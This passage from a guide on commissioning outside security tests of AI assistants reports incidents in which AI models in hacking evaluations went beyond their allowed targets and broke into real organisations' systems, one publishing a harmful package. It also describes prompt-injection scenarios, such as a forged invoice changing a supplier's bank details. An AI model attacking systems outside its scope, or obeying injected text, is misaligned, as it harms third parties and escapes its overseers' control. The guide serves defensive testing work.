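The repair cost can also vary. In the €50,000 case, the organisation might fix the flaw by removing a permission for €500. That repair would be worthwhile, but the test would still be worth only €4,410. If the flaw exposes personal data, the organisation may have a legal duty to fix it even if the repair costs more than it saves.

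### The last week before launch

Many teams leave the outside test until everything else is finished, often the week before launch. This is often the worst value, because the organisation pays full price when it is least able to act on the findings.

An organization that brings in outside testers just before launch has already told customers the date and trained its staff. If the testers find that public and private documents share one index, separating them would take weeks, so the team will be tempted to launch and promise to fix it later. Hurried repairs can create new flaws, and no time remains to test them. If developers are still making changes, the testers may even report on a version that nobody will use.

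Using the same invented figures, suppose that a repair at this stage costs €100,000 because it delays the launch, and that the organisation makes it in time only half the time. The value of the test falls from €66,600 to

$$0.30 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 \times (400{,}000 - 100{,}000) = 27{,}000$$

which is less than half the price. This somewhat understates the value, since a repair a month after launch still prevents some attacks. A late test can also be worthwhile if the likely findings are quick to fix, such as a weak password, or if the risk owner is truly willing to cancel the launch.

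A better plan is to stop adding features about six weeks before launch and have the outside specialists test that version. The team then has about a month for repairs, and the specialists return for a day or two in the last week to check the fixes. If the launch date can't move and the test hasn't started, the organisation may do better to launch the system with fewer permissions and have it tested before granting the rest.

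### Three deployments

A company buys its staff a writing assistant much like the one in the Irish browser example. The assistant works only with text that staff submit and can't change anything.

No law requires an outside test. Staff may paste in something sensitive, but strangers can't write to the assistant directly and it can't take actions, so it has at most one of the three features. The company probably lacks the skill to test the model, but that isn't a reason to hire someone, because the company couldn't redesign the product whatever the testers found, and the vendor's terms may forbid testing. If the worst loss is around €50,000, the value of a test under the formula is also zero.

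The company should read the vendor's independent assurance reports and check the settings. NCSC-IE has the Irish department confirm every month that no update has switched off its opt-out from model training, a check that takes minutes.

The answer changes if the vendor connects the assistant to staff mailboxes. Strangers' emails then reach the model, along with any confidential material in the mailboxes. A specialist could spend a day or two checking what the assistant can retrieve and whether its answers can load images from outside addresses. The company can act on the findings by changing the settings it controls or by refusing the connection.

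**An internal agent with write access** corrects records in the supplier database, including bank account numbers, when employees ask it to. It has access to sensitive data and can act, but it reads only what employees type.

No general law requires an outsider here, although a bank would have to arrange independent tests if the agent supported a critical function. The likely attackers are a few dishonest employees, so suppose the chance that someone exploits a flaw is 10% instead of 50%. With the other invented figures unchanged, the full test is worth

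$$0.30 \times 0.60 \times (80{,}000 - 30{,}000) = 9{,}000$$

and nobody should pay €60,000 for it. A short design review may still be worthwhile. If it costs €5,000, finds the flaw 30% of the time and reduces the cost of a repair to €5,000, it is worth €6,750. It has to take place before the agent gets write access. Somebody in the IT department who didn't build the agent can do the rest, by testing its permissions and counting its mistakes on a copy of the database.

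However, the label "internal" is often misleading. Suppose the company later lets the agent read suppliers' invoices to save typing. Anyone who can send an invoice can then get text to the model, and could forge an invoice with a false notice that a supplier's bank account has changed. The deployment then has all three features. If the chance of exploitation rises to 50%, the full test is worth €66,600 again.

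Before paying for that test, the company should adopt a rule that no change to a supplier's bank details takes effect until an employee has phoned the supplier on a number the company already has. This is cheap and blocks the most profitable attack. It also makes the test less valuable, because a successful injection can then do less harm.

The Irish department's chatbot answers the public and holds internal guidance, but can't change any records. Like the supplier agent, it has two of the three features, but it needs far more outside testing because several hundred thousand enquiries a year give attackers many opportunities. So the 10% estimate for the chance of exploitation would be much too low here.

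The law probably doesn't require outside specialists. The chatbot doesn't decide who is eligible for benefits, which should keep it out of Annex III, and the Irish guidelines are advisory. Their general checklist includes a red-team exercise or independent third-party verification, so an internal exercise could satisfy it. For the chatbot, though, NCSC-IE chooses outside specialists to attack both the model and the infrastructure, with particular attention to the public interface.

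That makes sense for a department building its first chatbot, since it is unlikely to employ anyone who attacks such systems. A leak of internal guidance might cost it less than the €800,000 in the example. But a citizen who follows wrong advice could lose a benefit, and the formula doesn't include that harm, so a calculated value slightly below the test's price wouldn't be a good reason to skip it.

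The department should buy a short design review before engineers build the public and internal parts. The full test should come once the system works, early enough to fix any problems before the caseworkers' pilot. After that, staff can rerun the saved attacks on each new model version, in addition to the yearly penetration test.

If the department later decides to let citizens change their address through the chatbot, the chatbot would have all three features. Outside specialists should test that function before it opens to the public, starting with whether one citizen can change another's address.

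## Contracting, running and reading an outside test

Suppose the booking platform has grown into a small company that can pay for ten days of outside testing. It has to choose a firm, agree on what the testers may attack and where, and act on what they find.

### Choosing the testers

Many firms that test websites now also offer to test AI, and a buyer can't tell from their brochures which have done it before. The most useful evidence of experience is a redacted report from an earlier test of an agent with tools. In a good report, each finding shows the text the testers sent, the command the model wrote in response, and the record or message that resulted. If a report mostly lists offensive or false answers, the firm probably tests chatbots and neglects the systems around them.

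The buyer should also ask who will do the work, since the expert at the sales meeting may not be on the team. It should also ask how many times the testers retry an attack that fails. If they try everything only once, they haven't adjusted to software that behaves differently from one attempt to the next.

NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, has published best practice for third-party evaluators, from choosing objectives to designing and running the test. The guidance puts particular emphasis on finding the most a model can do, so only part of it suits the booking platform. A buyer can still ask each bidder for its own written protocol, since a firm without one will probably improvise the test.

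Bidders should also state how much of the test people will carry out. *Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws* (Salivio, 2026) reports a survey of 455 security professionals at organisations with more than 500 employees. Automated scanning tools had missed critical flaws, according to 78% of security teams, and support for fully automated penetration testing had fallen from 29% to 9% in a year. Cobalt, which published the survey, sells penetration tests, and the 78% doesn't measure how often the tools miss flaws. The survey is still a reason to ask bidders what their staff will do that their software can't.

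Conflicts of interest are common in a field this small. A firm that also sells a prompt filter has a reason to find problems that a filter would solve, and one that works for the model's supplier may hesitate to blame the model. Irregular, an Israeli firm, tests models for the largest AI developers. Its co-founder Omer Nevo says in Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* that it also improves the models' defences and helps with their training. That means it is partly testing its own work, though this doesn't show that it softened any result. A small buyer can't insist on a firm with no such ties, but it can ask for a written list of them and for testers who earn nothing from selling products.

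### Scope, access and permission

The ranked list of risks should determine the scope. Each risk near the top becomes a task for the testers, and the company defines failure in a way that it can check in its own records:

| Risk | What the testers attempt | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of customers' records | Get another customer's booking while writing as an ordinary customer | Any other customer's record leaves the system, whether in a reply, an image address or a link |
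| Fraudulent messages | Make the assistant write to someone who hasn't contacted it | The email or Telegram log shows a message to an unlisted recipient |
| Outage | Make the assistant overload the database | A query runs past its time limit |
| Malicious plugin | Read the email plugin's code and watch its connections | The plugin can contact a server other than the mail provider's |

The company can exclude accidents, such as the model deleting paid bookings, from the outside test because its own staff can count the model's mistakes for less money.

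A commentary in SC Media lists what security teams normally settle before a penetration test: the targets, the excluded systems, the login details, the stop conditions, what happens if testers find production data, and how long they keep evidence. For an agent, the targets should include every tool, account and data source it can reach. Testers can't cover all of that in ten days, so the company should rank the tasks by importance. The testers can then drop the lowest-ranked tasks, provided they record which ones they dropped.

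The company should give the testers the data flow diagram, the system prompt, the permissions and the logs on the first day, so they don't spend paid days learning how the system works. An attacker wouldn't have these but could spend more than the testers' ten days on the attack.

Thieves may try to get the same access by attacking the testers. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, reported that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its API keys, the codes that let software use a model, and ran up substantial usage. In May attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive either time. The booking company should create separate keys for the test, cap what each can spend, and cancel them on the last day.

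Most of the test can run on a copy of the platform filled with invented customers. Before the test starts, someone should try to load an outside web page and send an email to an outside address from the copy, to confirm that neither works. The invented customers also need email addresses that can't belong to anybody, because a made-up address may turn out to be real. Internet standards reserve the endings .example and .test for such purposes.

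The company owns neither the model nor Telegram. Hostile messages can look like misuse to the model's provider, which may suspend the account and so shut down the live assistant. If the contract doesn't already allow testing, the company should ask the provider for permission in writing, giving the dates and kinds of attack, and use a separate account. That permission normally won't cover attacks on the provider's own servers. The testers should also keep the safety settings that customers get, so that the results apply to the assistant customers use.

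Both sides then agree that the testers should stop and phone a named person if they see real customer data, reach a system that isn't on the list, or find signs that someone else has already broken in. The testers should also stop if anything leaves the copy.

If the testers use AI agents to attack the system, someone has to watch the agents' network traffic and be able to cut it off. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) told agents in a hacking test which networks they could attack. It also gave them internet access to download tools but didn't explain how they could use that access, and some of them acted against outside services in 19 events. According to OpenAI (2026), whose model caused two of these events, AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began. AISI's staff contained the activity within about an hour.

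### The Irregular incidents

In Irregular's tests, nobody was watching for outside traffic because everyone believed the models had no connection to the internet. The firm builds simulated company networks and scores how well unreleased models break into them. The exercises here were capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to find hidden information.

Some machines in these exercises had internet access, although the models had been told there was none. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular. In one exercise, Irregular had also given the fictional target company a name that matched a real internet domain. When models had trouble reaching the fictional company, a few attacked the real one.

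Anthropic discovered this after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In the most serious incident, they accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that 15 real systems ran. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

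Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which appeared on 9 September, later added a fourth incident from January 2026, bringing the total to seven runs. The first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and staff came across them in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had its own model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

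Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it wrote that the models believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had been too quick to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and reckless in trying to finish the task.

The public learned about the fault in stages:

- On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and Google by the end of the month.
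- Anthropic published its account on 30 July.
- OpenAI followed on 4 August. Meta confirmed a similar breach the same week and promised a full account, as The Indian Express reported.
- On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May.

Google had not announced the hacks publicly because the model did no damage, but it made sure that the three companies knew, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). The newspaper also counts the Hugging Face break-in among Irregular's cases, but OpenAI describes it as a separate incident. After Google's statement, Irregular confirmed that all four developers' cases came from one issue, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks*. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026)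 therefore treats the cases more as a failure of supplier management than as four developers losing control of four models.

Irregular's other clients had little information in the meantime. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported on 7 August that the firm had declined to say whether the fault affected anyone else. The firm later said it had already told Google by then.

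Irregular's public report, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, attributes the matching name to human oversight. Irregular writes that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests. It says it waited to publish out of respect for its customers' own disclosures. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, computer scientist Alan Woodward complains that the report contains no dates, no named owners for the fixes, and nothing an outsider could check. Irregular's report also omits the total number of incidents.

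At an event in London on 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said that staff had not set up the isolation as intended and that the models had not got around any safeguards. Bloomberg quotes him as calling the fix "actually very straightforward" and saying it took place the same day "where everything happened". The incidents go back to January, so he presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the fault. The open connection had gone unnoticed for about six months.

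### Which lessons carry over

These tests measured how well models running without their usual safeguards could hack networks that Irregular had built. In a test of the booking assistant, people would attack the company's own system with its normal settings. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that an ordinary penetration test will harm strangers, unless the testers let AI agents do the attacking.

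They do show why somebody should check the isolation directly. With six such runs in 141,006, a person who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them. One attempt to load an outside page from the test machine would have revealed the open connection.

In a test that should have no internet access, any outside connection is a fault, whatever the model is doing. Irregular argues that monitoring such tests is hard because the logs are full of attacks that the models are supposed to carry out, but this only makes the models' behaviour hard to judge. Experts quoted in Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* said that monitoring could have detected the connection in time to stop the experiment.

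The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but stating this did not block access. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were in scope. Testers who use agents should list the permitted targets in the instructions and block everything else at the network.

Lahav's remark about time pressure applies to buyers too. If the booking company wants results in three days, the testers will probably skip the setup checks before anything else. Spending the first of the ten days on the environment leaves nine for attacks, which is a reasonable tradeoff.

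### Contract terms proposed after the incidents

The commentary in SC Media points out that most contracts require a tester to report only what goes wrong in that customer's own test. A client of Irregular with such a contract might never have heard about a fault that the firm discovered through Anthropic. The column proposes three additional terms:

- **A record of each run.** The tester supplies the date, the version of the test environment, the network rules actually in force, the list of targets, the model and its safety settings, whether other customers shared the environment, and a reference number for the stored evidence.
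- **Notice of shared defects.** If the tester finds a serious fault in a configuration or service that the customer's test used, it tells the customer, even if the fault came to light in somebody else's test.
- **A check of past runs.** After such a discovery, the customer can ask the tester which of its earlier runs used the faulty configuration, and get an answer.

Anthropic's fourth incident supports including the first and third terms. The company had to search transcripts for signs of internet access, and its first search missed some. A reliable record of each run's network rules would have let the company look up the affected runs.

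The column gives no example of a testing firm that has accepted these terms. A small buyer can probably get the record, because the testers have to choose all these settings anyway and writing them down takes little time. The buyer should keep its own copy in case the firm closes or deletes its files.

The firm may also agree to the notice clause, which requires nothing of it until it has a fault to report. But a customer can hardly tell whether a firm is withholding a fault, so this clause depends on the firm's honesty.

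The right to have past runs checked is useful only while the records exist, so the contract needs a retention period, perhaps 12 months. Most buyers also want testers to delete customers' data quickly. Testers can do this and still keep the records, because a record of settings doesn't need to contain any personal data.

A small buyer can avoid much of the problem by running the test copy itself, because it then controls the network rules and has its own logs. The three terms still matter for whatever the testers bring, such as automated attack tools and the server where they store their findings.

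A small buyer is unlikely to get unlimited compensation or the right to inspect the firm's offices. It should still ask for a sentence in the contract on who informs an outside party harmed by the test, and who pays. The Irregular case offers little guidance on this, because when The Record wrote about Irregular's report, neither the firm nor its customers had said publicly whether any affected organisation was considering legal action.

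If even ten days cost too much, the company can pay an outsider to review its own tests. OpenAI did something similar when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. It had tested how far someone could retrain the models for harm. Repeating those tests would have taken a lot of resources, so it asked outside assessors to review the methods and results and recommend improvements. For the booking company, an experienced tester might spend two days reading the test plan and results. This would show which attacks the staff forgot, but the reviewer might not notice a badly run test.

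### Reading results that vary between attempts

Suppose the testers send the assistant 100 hostile emails and none of them works. If each email has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of a clean run of $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually ask which values of $p$ would make such a run very unlikely, meaning less than 5% likely. The borderline is

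$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 attempts this gives about 3%. A system that gives in to 3% of such emails would still pass the test about one time in twenty, so the test can't rule that rate out. At 3%, 10,000 hostile messages would produce about 300 successes. More attempts lower the limit:

| Attempts without a success | Highest rate still plausible | Successes in 10,000 hostile messages at that rate |
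|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The 3% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. The estimate is also imprecise when a few attempts succeed. If two emails in 100 work, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

The calculation also assumes that the test emails resemble real attacks. Attackers change their wording until something works, so a test with a fixed list of emails usually understates the risk. If the testers sent one email 100 times, the limit applies only to that email. The limit also rises from 3% to about 3.7% if the program that scores the replies misses one successful attack in five.

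An average success rate can also hide a reliable attack. Suppose the testers try 20 different emails five times each, and one of them works every time while the rest always fail. The average success rate is 5%, but an attacker who finds that email will succeed every time. The company should ask for the results of each attack separately.

None of this is necessary for limits that ordinary software enforces, such as the list of approved recipients. The testers should look for different ways around the list instead of repeating one request.

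### Estimating how many flaws remain

Using the method described earlier, the company can compare the outsiders' findings with its own staff's to estimate roughly how many flaws both missed. Suppose staff find 12 flaws, outsiders find 10, and six are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The two teams have found 16 different flaws, so about four remain.

The estimate is very uncertain with numbers this small. The usual formula for the margin of error puts the total at up to about 25, so none to nine flaws could remain. The estimate also depends on how people match the lists. If two of the six shared findings were different flaws with similar descriptions, the overlap would be four and the estimated total 30. The teams would then have found 18, leaving an estimated 12 still to find.

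The method assumes that the teams work independently, that all flaws are equally easy to find, and that the system stays the same. Differences in difficulty cause the largest error. In a system with 30 flaws, for example, each of two teams might have an 80% chance of finding any of the ten easy ones and a 10% chance of finding any of the 20 hard ones. On average, each team would find ten flaws and 6.6 would be found by both, which gives an estimated total of about 15. Together the teams would have found about 13 different flaws, so the estimate would suggest that fewer than two remain, when about 17 do.

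The estimate can also be much too high if staff test the permissions while outsiders concentrate on the model, because their lists will hardly overlap. Both teams therefore need the same scope. Even then, the company should treat four as a likely minimum for the number of flaws left, because easy flaws are the more common source of error.

A company without its own testers can plant some known weaknesses in the test copy, such as a dummy account with an obvious password. If it plants five, testers with a 60% chance of finding each one would find fewer than two only about 9% of the time, so the company has good reason to doubt the rest of their results if they find just one. Finding all five proves less, because planted flaws tend to be easy to find. The company has to pay for the time testers spend on the planted flaws and keep those flaws out of the live system.

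### From the report to the repairs

The testers should report serious flaws by phone the day they find them. For each finding, the written report should include the exact text they sent, the version and settings of the system, the number of attempts and successes, what the assistant did, and a suggested repair. It should also grade the harm on the company's own scale, so the findings fit into the existing ranking of risks.

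The report also has to state what the testers didn't try. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell describes audits of large systems in which two auditors find real problems in the areas they had time to reach, and he calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He was talking about six researchers examining a frontier developer, but two testers with ten days have the same problem on a smaller scale.

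Many engagements fail after this point because nobody is responsible for the findings. If the booking company sends its list of 16 flaws to the whole team, each developer may assume that someone else is dealing with the awkward ones. The risk owner should assign every serious finding to a named person, with a deadline and a test that will show whether the repair worked. If the company decides not to repair something, the risk owner accepts the remaining risk in writing. Woodward criticised Irregular's report for lacking much the same details.

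The retest needs enough attempts to be informative. Suppose an attack worked twice in 100 tries, and its true success rate is 2%. After the repair, the testers try it 20 times and it fails every time. That would happen 67% of the time even if the repair had done nothing. They need about 150 tries, all failures, for good evidence that the repair helped. The company should agree on the number of tries in the contract, since the original price often includes a quick retest.

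Outside tests also often fail because the scope omits the assistant's tools. If the company pays for a test of "the chatbot", the testers may spend ten days in the chat window without checking whether the assistant can email a stranger or what the database account can open. To prevent this, the company can compare the scope with the data flow diagram before signing. Every arrow that crosses a trust boundary should appear either in the scope or on a list of deliberate exclusions.

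Other engagements fail later, because nobody repeats the tests after a model change. In Professional Security's *AI gaps*, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, argues that periodic testing relied on systems staying stable and that organisations now need continuous testing. HackerOne runs bug bounties, so it has a commercial interest in this view. The booking company can do much of the continuous testing itself by rerunning the testers' saved attacks after every update. A weekly run would also help to reveal model changes the provider makes without notice.

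Finally, companies misuse reports as certificates. For example, a salesperson might send a large customer the summary, which contains the words "no critical findings", a year after the test. By then the assistant has a new model and can issue refunds, and the customer can't tell that neither was tested. A less misleading summary would give the dates, the version tested, the number of testers and days, and the main things they didn't test. It would also include an expiry condition, such as the next change that reopens the risk assessment. The company can send this summary to customers, along with the date of the latest retest.
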